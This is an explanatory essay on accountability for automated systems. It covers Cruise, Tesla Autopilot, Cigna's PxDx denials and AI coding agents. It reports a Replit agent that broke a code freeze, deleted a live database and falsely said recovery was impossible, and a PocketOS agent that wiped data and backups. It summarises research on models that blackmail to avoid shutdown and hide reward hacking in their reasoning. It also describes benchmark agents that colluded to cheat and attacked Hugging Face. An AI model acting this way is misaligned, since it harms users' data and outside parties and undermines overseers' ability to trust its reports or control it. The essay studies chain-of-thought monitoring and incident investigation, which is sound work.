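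Cruise and GM had hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to conduct that inquiry. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. According to Cruise, they found that the evidence so far did not establish any intention to mislead regulators in the briefings on 3 October. They concluded that Cruise had tried in good faith to show the full video but had wrongly relied on it to inform regulators. They also found that senior staff had concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car rather than the Nissan for the original collision. Cruise never corrected its press statement after learning about the dragging, as IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* noted, and the lawyers described the DMV's suspension as a self-inflicted wound.

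Cruise accepted the criticism, apologised and published the report, showing more candour than most companies would. The inquiry still had limits. Smith (2024), a Stanford affiliate who writes about automated driving, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its parent company, GM. The lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length. Although GM had also commissioned the report, they included none of its internal discussions and almost nothing of what the two companies had said to each other.

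Bad connections might explain what regulators missed on a video call, but Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA, which requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. Cruise mentioned the dragging in its report 30 days after the crash, when the DMV had already suspended its permit. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in return for a deferred prosecution.

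The admission doesn't directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, which concerned the spoken briefings. But it shows how much an investigation's result depends on who conducts it. Lawyers working for the company found a failure of judgement and leadership, while federal prosecutors obtained an admission of a crime. The fines totalled $2 million, a small sum for a company of GM's size. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more, and GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

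### Key Largo and the data that Tesla said it did not have

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla.

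Tesla's cars record a lot of data, but for years the plaintiffs couldn't get the data and video from the seconds before this crash. Tesla said it did not have them. According to the Associated Press's account of the verdict, the plaintiffs then hired a forensic expert who recovered the evidence. The plaintiffs argued that the car had sent the data to Tesla shortly after the crash and that the company had hidden or lost it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and hadn't thought the data was there.

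Tesla's explanation may be true. A large company can easily lose track of one file, especially if the employees who answer lawyers' requests don't run the servers. But an honest mistake affected the plaintiffs much as concealment would have. They got the data only because they could afford an expert who could extract it, and most people injured by a car could not afford one.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, 67 percent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement,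 according to Electrek (2026).

Tesla maintains that McGee alone caused the crash. It says he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and that no car could have prevented the collision. The plaintiffs say that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car contributed. They relied partly on the name "Autopilot" and on public claims by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Crash data can test Tesla's claim about the accelerator, but the jury needed McGee's testimony and Tesla's advertising to judge what he believed when he took his eyes off the road.

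In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Several business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, supported the appeal.

Much of the appeal concerns the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns for free markets, argues against them in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), saying that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Only the claim about Tesla's conduct seems to matter much. A company can cause the smaller part of an injury and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, so the driver's 67 percent share of the responsibility doesn't by itself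 rule out punitive damages.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court multiplied only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million. The plaintiffs filed their answer in September. In November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, according to Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. More than seven years after the crash, the courts had not made a final decision on whether Tesla must pay.

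### The same conduct, different answers

Vasquez and McGee were both supposed to watch the road while software drove, and both were paying attention to a phone instead. Tesla lost in court and Uber did not, even though Uber had, if anything, more control over Vasquez than Tesla had over McGee. Uber employed her, trained her, set her rules and had a camera pointed at her, whereas McGee was a customer in his own car.

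The difference is mostly due to what each forum had to decide. Prosecutors in Arizona had to decide whether they could prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and a criminal court can't find a company one-third guilty. The jurors in Miami only had to find the plaintiffs' claims about fault more likely than not, and they could divide the blame. A civil jury might well have given Uber a large share too, but Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury considered it. Better data about the last 5.6 seconds would not have changed any of this.

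Access to the data differed just as much. In Tempe, Uber cooperated, and the NTSB confirmed that its data matched the Volvo's factory-installed recorders, which held some of the same information about the car's movements. Investigators also had the streaming service's records, which contradicted Vasquez's account. In San Francisco, officials depended on Cruise to show them its video and explain it. In Key Largo, the plaintiffs had to recover evidence that Tesla had told them it didn't have. UN rules now require data recorders in some automated cars, but a recorder is of limited use to an injured person who needs the manufacturer's help to read it.

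## Insurance claims denied by doctors in about a second

Unlike a car's software, which has to decide in a second or two, a health insurer can take a day to decide whether to pay a claim, but it has a large number of claims to review. In many US states, a company doctor has to review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

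### How PxDx worked

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test in the autumn of 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter carried the signature of Cheryl Dopke, one of the doctors, called medical directors, whom Cigna employs to review claims.

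Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company kept a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it would cover each one. Software compared the codes on each bill with the list. Cigna automatically paid the claims that matched and sent the rest to a medical director. Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors never saw the patients' records and signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

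Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, said an ordinary denial involved a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills without looking at them. PxDx made it cheap to deny them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per claim, so a proper review of each one would probably have cost more than it saved.

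A former official who helped conceive the system said he and his colleagues thought it might be in a "legal gray zone", but Cigna's lawyers approved it. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Van Terheyden appealed his, and a second Cigna doctor upheld it because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. One bad denial doesn't show that most of the others were wrong, and Muney maintained that PxDx only picked out claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

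### A hundred hours or twenty-five thousand

The counts come from internal Cigna records, including a scorecard that medical directors received every month. Cigna tracked the counts closely to measure how quickly its doctors worked, whereas Knight's staff didn't read their error emails and Uber's supervisors rarely watched their footage. According to the scorecard, Dopke denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Another medical director handled more than 80,000 in the same period, and a third denied more than 63,000 in two months early that year. If these were the same two months, these three directors made most of the 300,000 denials.

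At the reported speed, all the reviews together took

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours.

If each doctor had instead spent five minutes on a claim, which is not long to open a file, read it and check the policy, the reviews would have taken

300,000 × 5 minutes = 1,500,000 minutes = 25,000 hours.

A full-time doctor works about 320 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed about 78 doctors who did nothing else.

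Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, but didn't offer another. ProPublica doesn't describe time stamps for individual claims, so an outsider can't check how the average in Cigna's documents was calculated.

The counts are damaging enough without it. If Dopke worked 320 hours in those two months and spent all of them on PxDx, she had

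320 × 3,600 ÷ 121,000 ≈ 9.5 seconds per claim.

If she had worked day and night for all 59 days, she would have had 42 seconds for each claim. So unless the scorecard is wrong or somebody else did the work, she can't have read those patients' records. But the letter to van Terheyden had a doctor's signature on it, and a patient can't tell from a signature how long the doctor spent.

### Why a plausible time proves little

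Time stamps could show whether a doctor reviewed a particular claim before denying it. The system could log when she opens the claim, opens the patient's file and signs her decision. If she signed 50 denials within ten seconds without opening any of the patients' files, the company can't maintain that she read them. Investigators would need the opening times as well as the signing times, because a conscientious doctor might spend all morning studying 50 claims and then sign them together at noon.

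The time stamps show only the maximum time a doctor could have spent on a claim. If five minutes passed between opening and signing, she may have read the file, or she may have answered her email. A company that expects auditors to check the times could also program the "deny" button to stay grey for a few minutes.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna told the reporters that their account was "biased and incomplete" and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It gave a fuller answer later, in a press release (Cigna (2023)) and on a web page of eight "key facts". Cigna made these points there:

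- PxDx speeds up payments to doctors. It matches the codes on a bill with the diagnoses in Cigna's published coverage policies. A doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal.
- The review takes place after treatment, so it never denies anyone care.
- It covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. More than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test.
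- Cigna automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through PxDx. The denials are less than 1 percent of all its claims.
- Most patients pay nothing extra, because a provider in Cigna's network should not bill them for a denied claim.
- The software is simple sorting technology, more than a decade old, and involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning.
- Medicare and Medicaid, the government health programmes, use similar processes, and so do other insurers. Cigna goes further because medical directors review the mismatches and will discuss them with the patient's doctor.
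- The savings go to Cigna's clients, such as employers, and its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

Some of this is fair. PxDx appears to be a lookup table, and people who call it AI are wrong. It is still an algorithm in the ordinary sense, a fixed procedure that a computer follows, though Cigna (2025) denied that in court. Being refused a $350 payment after a blood test is also much less serious than being refused the test.

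The 94 percent figure, though, describes what the software did with the claims that matched, not how the doctors handled the rest. The comparison with Medicare is also weaker than it looks, since ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna could argue that comparing two codes needs no medical judgement, and that a doctor who spent five minutes on it would waste most of that time. That may well be true, but then it's hard to see why Cigna's policies said that a medical director would make the decision.

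### What the plaintiffs have to prove

That promise is now central to *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action that patients filed in California in July 2023. The latest ruling on the substance is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. At that stage Judge Dale Drozd had to assume that most of what the plaintiffs alleged was true, so the ruling doesn't establish how Cigna's doctors behaved.

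Drozd rejected Cigna's argument that it had kept its promise because doctors used PxDx. He held that Cigna could not reasonably read its plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He therefore allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the terms of the plans under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. He also allowed a claim under California law, which lets only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that if the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they couldn't even have overseen the algorithm.

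The plaintiffs also lost several claims. Drozd dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, lost their claims about PxDx because they couldn't show that Cigna had used it on them. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient, and that Cigna's files held no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx but had no evidence. Cigna may not have used PxDx on Kisting-Leung, since her claim was for an ultrasound and Cigna says it doesn't use PxDx for most of those, but the only records that could have proved her case were Cigna's.

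Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, mentioned in his complaint a 2016 letter that named PxDx. Drozd ruled that two of his claims were filed too late, partly because the letter should have alerted him. A month later, in its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna denied having sent the letter.

A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). That leaves Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, who is the only plaintiff on the state-law claim. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the suit began.

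To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that Cigna used PxDx on their claims and that the software, not a doctor, decided that their treatment was unnecessary. They probably don't have to prove that the treatment was necessary, because their remaining claims concern how Cigna decided. To represent other patients, they must also persuade the court that Cigna treated them all in much the same way. Cigna says it didn't, because the reasons for denial differed from test to test, some patients appealed, and many never received a bill. It also says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they signed. Even if the court accepts this account, it may still have to decide whether that review counts as a medical decision.

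### What UnitedHealth had to disclose

In a similar dispute in Minnesota, the plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to refuse care after hospital stays, although the policies promised that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court has not yet ruled on that.

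In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over:

- its policies and training for such claims at skilled nursing facilities, from January 2017, more than two years before it began using nH Predict
- documents on how nH Predict works, who developed it and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions
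- the savings it expected on this care, and documents on its purchase of naviHealth for this purpose
- documents from government investigations into its use of AI for these claims
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend care
- the records of its AI Review Board on nH Predict, and the board's members
- the names of the doctors and coordinators who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients, and of the people who trained such staff to use the program.

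UnitedHealth could withhold nH Predict's source code, data and rules, and the medical guidelines behind it. This makes sense if the only question is who made the decisions, since an employee's bonus scheme may be better evidence of that than the code. It also makes it harder for the plaintiffs to test whether the program's predictions were any good. Elkins gave the company 21 days. The *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) extended that deadline in May.

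### Evidence that a person really decided

Even if Cigna hired the 78 doctors, they might not catch the software's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He thought the policies could do harm by making a faulty tool look safe and shifting blame to the person overseeing it. He wanted agencies, before adopting a tool, to produce evidence that people can oversee it. The same doubt applies to the EU's AI Act, which also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

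An insurer could collect such evidence fairly easily, starting with the time available per case, which is the number of working hours divided by the number of claims. A regulator could ask for this figure before the system goes into use, and nine and a half seconds would have failed any sensible test.

The override rate, meaning how often reviewers reject the software's recommendation, is better evidence of whether doctors checked the claims. Suppose, for illustration, that PxDx wrongly flagged 2 percent of the claims it sent to doctors. Careful doctors would have reversed about 6,000 of every 300,000. If the actual doctors reversed none, either the software was nearly perfect or nobody was checking. The number of successful appeals is a poor substitute for the override rate because so few patients appeal.

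Seeded errors can distinguish good software from absent reviewers. The company slips made-up claims that it plainly ought to pay into the queue of proposed denials and counts how many the reviewer rescues. With 100 such claims, a doctor who catches errors only 5 percent of the time would still have just a

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 percent

chance of missing every one. A score of zero would be very hard to explain away. Reviewers shouldn't know which claims are fake, and someone outside the claims department should keep the results, since a manager whose scorecard rewards speed has little reason to go looking for zeros.

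## Replit's deleted database and the agent's account of it

Lawyers can question Cigna's doctors under oath about how they reached a decision. When an AI agent causes damage, people tend to question the agent, which will nearly always produce an answer. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. It then produced a written confession and wrongly told the customer that he could not get the data back.

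The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses. He was trying "vibe coding", building software by describing it to an AI in ordinary language, and enjoyed it at first. By 17 July he had spent over $800 on top of his $25 monthly plan, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), which followed the story through his posts.

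On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. He had told it to make no more changes without explicit permission. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reported from his screenshots that the agent had still run a command called "db:push". Developers normally use this kind of command to make a database's structure match new code, but doing so can destroy data.

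Lemkin's "code freeze" was an instruction typed in a chat, which the software did not enforce. On 20 July he posted that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and said the agent broke his again seconds later.

He also said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. In SaaStr's account, the warnings were about the code freeze. The Register reports the remark just after describing a different fault, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The full transcript would show what the warnings were about, but the public has seen mainly screenshots.

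After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback covered database changes. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. Lemkin called the false answer a lie, but the missing documents are enough to explain it, because a language model without the facts will often give a plausible answer. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the answer.

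### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 a similar accident hit PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

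By Crane's account, the agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token whose permissions PocketOS had not understood. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that Railway asked for no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, and that Crane blamed this design more than the model. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that PocketOS was down for 30 hours but eventually recovered the data.

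Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to be skeptical of some details because they came from the chatbot. The deletion itself is better supported, because Railway's servers received the command and Railway could check it without asking the agent.

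### Who answered, and what the contracts provided

Masad publicly called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported, but Replit does not appear to have published the postmortem. Lemkin has a large following on X, and a less well-known customer might have received no response beyond a support ticket.

Replit also began separating the database that developers experiment on from the one that serves live users. A spokesperson said in The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) that developers previously had to set this up themselves. Lemkin took some of the blame for not realising that he was working on a single shared database. But Replit advertised its product to people who can't code, who could hardly know that they needed two databases.

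Replit's contracts leave most of the risk with the customer. Its business terms of February 2026 provide the platform "as is", make customers responsible for activity under their accounts, and exclude claims for lost profits (Replit, 2026). They also limit Replit's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The terms in force in July 2025 may have differed. Under the 2026 business terms, Lemkin could have claimed at most about $830 for his spending up to 17 July, plus whatever he paid between then and the deletion. Replit's consumer terms of August 2026 exclude even direct damages as far as the law allows, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents.

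A separate Replit page says the company is responsible for backups and for the agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Customers are responsible for their prompts, reviewing the code, approving sensitive actions and reading the logs of who did what. Other companies have similar terms. Cognition, which makes a rival coding agent, disclaims liability in its *Master Services Agreement* if a customer fails to review the output.

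This division is reasonable when the agent stops and asks, but Lemkin's agent didn't, so he had nothing to approve. California's new law would prevent Replit from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not obviously override a limit on damages that the customer has accepted.

Lemkin's connection to the model's developer was even less direct. He was using Anthropic's Claude models, according to The Stack, but he was Replit's customer. Crane could blame at least three suppliers, and each of them could blame a decision by another supplier or by PocketOS.

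### An explanation is new text

When Lemkin asked why it had deleted the database, the agent replied that it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results. It also said it had destroyed months of work, though Lemkin had been using Replit for only about nine days. He may have collected some of the records earlier, but the agent may also have written "months of work" because people often do in this sort of confession.

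A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word, given all the text so far. When someone asks it to explain a deletion, it generates an answer in the same way from the conversation, which includes the command and the angry question. It doesn't have to look up a stored reason first. It may describe the command correctly because the command is in the conversation, but the motive it gives is usually an inference that another reader of the transcript could have made.

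The way a person questions an agent also affects the account it gives. Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* notes that Lemkin asked the agent for a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes asking ChatGPT about its advice to hire a giraffe as chief executive, which it had never given. ChatGPT can apologise for such invented advice as fluently as for a real mistake.

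A model's explanation of its answer can be far from the process that produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

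Models may have some access to their own processing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted patterns representing particular concepts into models' internal activity and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. At that rate, a model's account of its own processing is not much use to an investigator.

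### Whether the chain of thought gives the real reason

A chain of thought seems a better record, since the model writes it before acting. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. They corrected for switches due to chance.

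Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both mentioned them less often on harder questions. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where it could earn points by exploiting a planted flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw in over 99 percent of cases, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

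So if the reasoning never mentions a factor, that does little to rule it out. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a hint did or didn't sway a model. If the model mentions 25 percent of the hints it uses, and never claims to have used one when it hasn't, then after reading reasoning that omits the hint, the investigator should put the probability at

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43 percent.

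That is barely lower than before.

Planning a long task differs from using a simple hint, however, because a model can use the hint without writing anything down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) with hints too complicated for models to use without writing out their reasoning. Models that used these hints almost always showed it in their reasoning.

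*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI, measured how well one model could detect misbehaviour and other properties of another model's conduct. The monitor did considerably better when it could read the other model's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and final answers, and longer reasoning generally helped. It also did better when the researchers asked the other model a follow-up question and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the reply. Questioning an agent afterwards can therefore yield useful evidence if someone checks the answers.

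Investigators might also worry that a model could write its reasoning to mislead them. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues tested a related ability in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) by instructing models to reason in particular ways, such as without using certain words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7 percent of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9 percent in its final answer. This is reassuring for now, but developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, and newer ones may differ.

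A model can also state a reason that has little effect on what it does. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an executive who plans to shut them down. Some of the models' reasoning mentioned self-preservation, but when the researchers regenerated the reasoning many times without those sentences, the rate of blackmail changed little. Someone who read only one of those transcripts would probably have taken self-preservation for the motive.

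Customers often can't read a model's original reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally shown them summaries instead, so an investigator who wants the full text may have to get it from the developer.

### Why a rerun may turn out differently

An investigator could instead give the same model the same conversation and see whether it deletes the database again. If it doesn't, that proves very little, because the software normally draws each token at random from the probabilities the model calculates, and two runs can diverge at any point.

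Always taking the most probable token removes this randomness but may not make the runs identical. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the total. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the order of addition can change with the size of the batch, so other customers' requests can alter the answer.

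He asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. After He rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses matched. Providers could do the same, but their models would run somewhat more slowly.

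For an agent, one different word can lead to a different command, which returns a different result. If each of 200 steps had a 99 percent chance of matching the original, a rerun would match all the way through only

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent

of the time.

An accident also becomes harder to reproduce as the model and the software around it change. A developer may retire a model or update the version behind the same name. Replit changed its platform within days of Lemkin's complaint. According to Replit's *Development and production*, agent sessions now connect to the development database. This protects later customers, but an investigator who repeated Lemkin's prompts today would be testing a different setup.

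A fair rerun would need someone to have kept:

- the exact version of the model, in working order, with its sampling settings
- the harness, including its hidden instructions and the descriptions of its tools
- everything the model had in front of it, including any summary that replaced earlier conversation
- every command and the result it returned
- a copy of the files, database and permissions as they stood just before the act.

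Logs supply only part of what a rerun needs, whatever their format or resistance to tampering. Recorded results aren't enough either, because once the agent issues a new command, it needs a working copy of the environment to produce a result.

Replit's checkpoints are a good start, since SaaStr reports that after the incident they captured the workspace, the conversation and the state of the database. But the quick-start guide quoted by The Stack says a rollback discards later changes, including the AI's conversation context. A customer who rushes to roll back and recover lost data might lose the account of how it disappeared, unless Replit keeps another copy.

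### Changing one thing at a time

An investigator with such a copy can test the agent's explanation. Lemkin's agent blamed empty query results, so the investigator could run the last part of the session 200 times with empty results and 200 times with normal ones, keeping everything else the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent deletes the database in 30 of the runs with empty results and 2 of the runs with normal ones.

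The rates would be 15 percent and 1 percent, a gap too large to put down to luck. The empty results would have made deletion much more likely. About 2 of the 30 deletions would probably have happened anyway, so the chance that the empty results were necessary for any one of them is at least roughly

(15 − 1) ÷ 15 ≈ 93 percent.

A civil court deciding what is more likely than not could use a figure like this if the reruns resembled the original closely enough. If the two rates had been the same, the agent's claim that it panicked would not have explained the deletion. The investigator could also vary the model or the wording of the freeze. Reruns with a confirmation step that the agent can't skip would show how much difference Replit's design made.

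Rare acts take many more reruns to detect. If an agent deletes a database in 2 percent of runs, an investigator needs 149 reruns for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and would learn almost nothing from 20 reruns without a deletion. Someone has to pay for all these reruns, and Lemkin could not have done them alone. He had his prompts and screenshots, but Replit controlled the harness and the checkpoints, and Anthropic controlled the model.

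## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI held most of the evidence because it had trained the models, run the test they were taking and stored the transcripts. It let three outside researchers read many of the transcripts, on terms it largely set.

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without access to the open internet. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

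Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers hadn't intended. Agents stuck on these tasks searched for ways to cheat, and on 8 July they began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. These figures come from a report by three outside researchers, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

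The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face shut the agents out. By then they had run code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

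On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own network started a separate investigation. A day later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face to warn it. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and OpenAI learned through this contact that it was responsible for the attack (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July in a post that it later updated with news of the outside review.

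Nearly eleven and a half hours passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the first command that an agent ran on its servers. Somebody reading the agents' messages that morning would have had plenty of time to stop them, whereas Knight Capital had about six seconds to keep its loss small. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack with its own agents.

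### Three investigators and seven questions

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another organisation that studies the risks of AI. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
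4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, and the answer was yes, mostly because of the impossible tasks. All seven questions concern the agents and the test. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intrusion had spread, whether OpenAI had investigated it properly or planned the right remedies, and how training had produced the behaviour.

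The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore saw almost no data on the earlier warnings and none from 19 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### How the findings changed with the data

OpenAI and the investigators had planned a two-day visit. The investigators first had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

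OpenAI invited them back on 5 August for another two days. They worked out that their transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30 percent. OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which is a sensible way to find the worst behaviour but makes them a poor guide to what the agents typically did.

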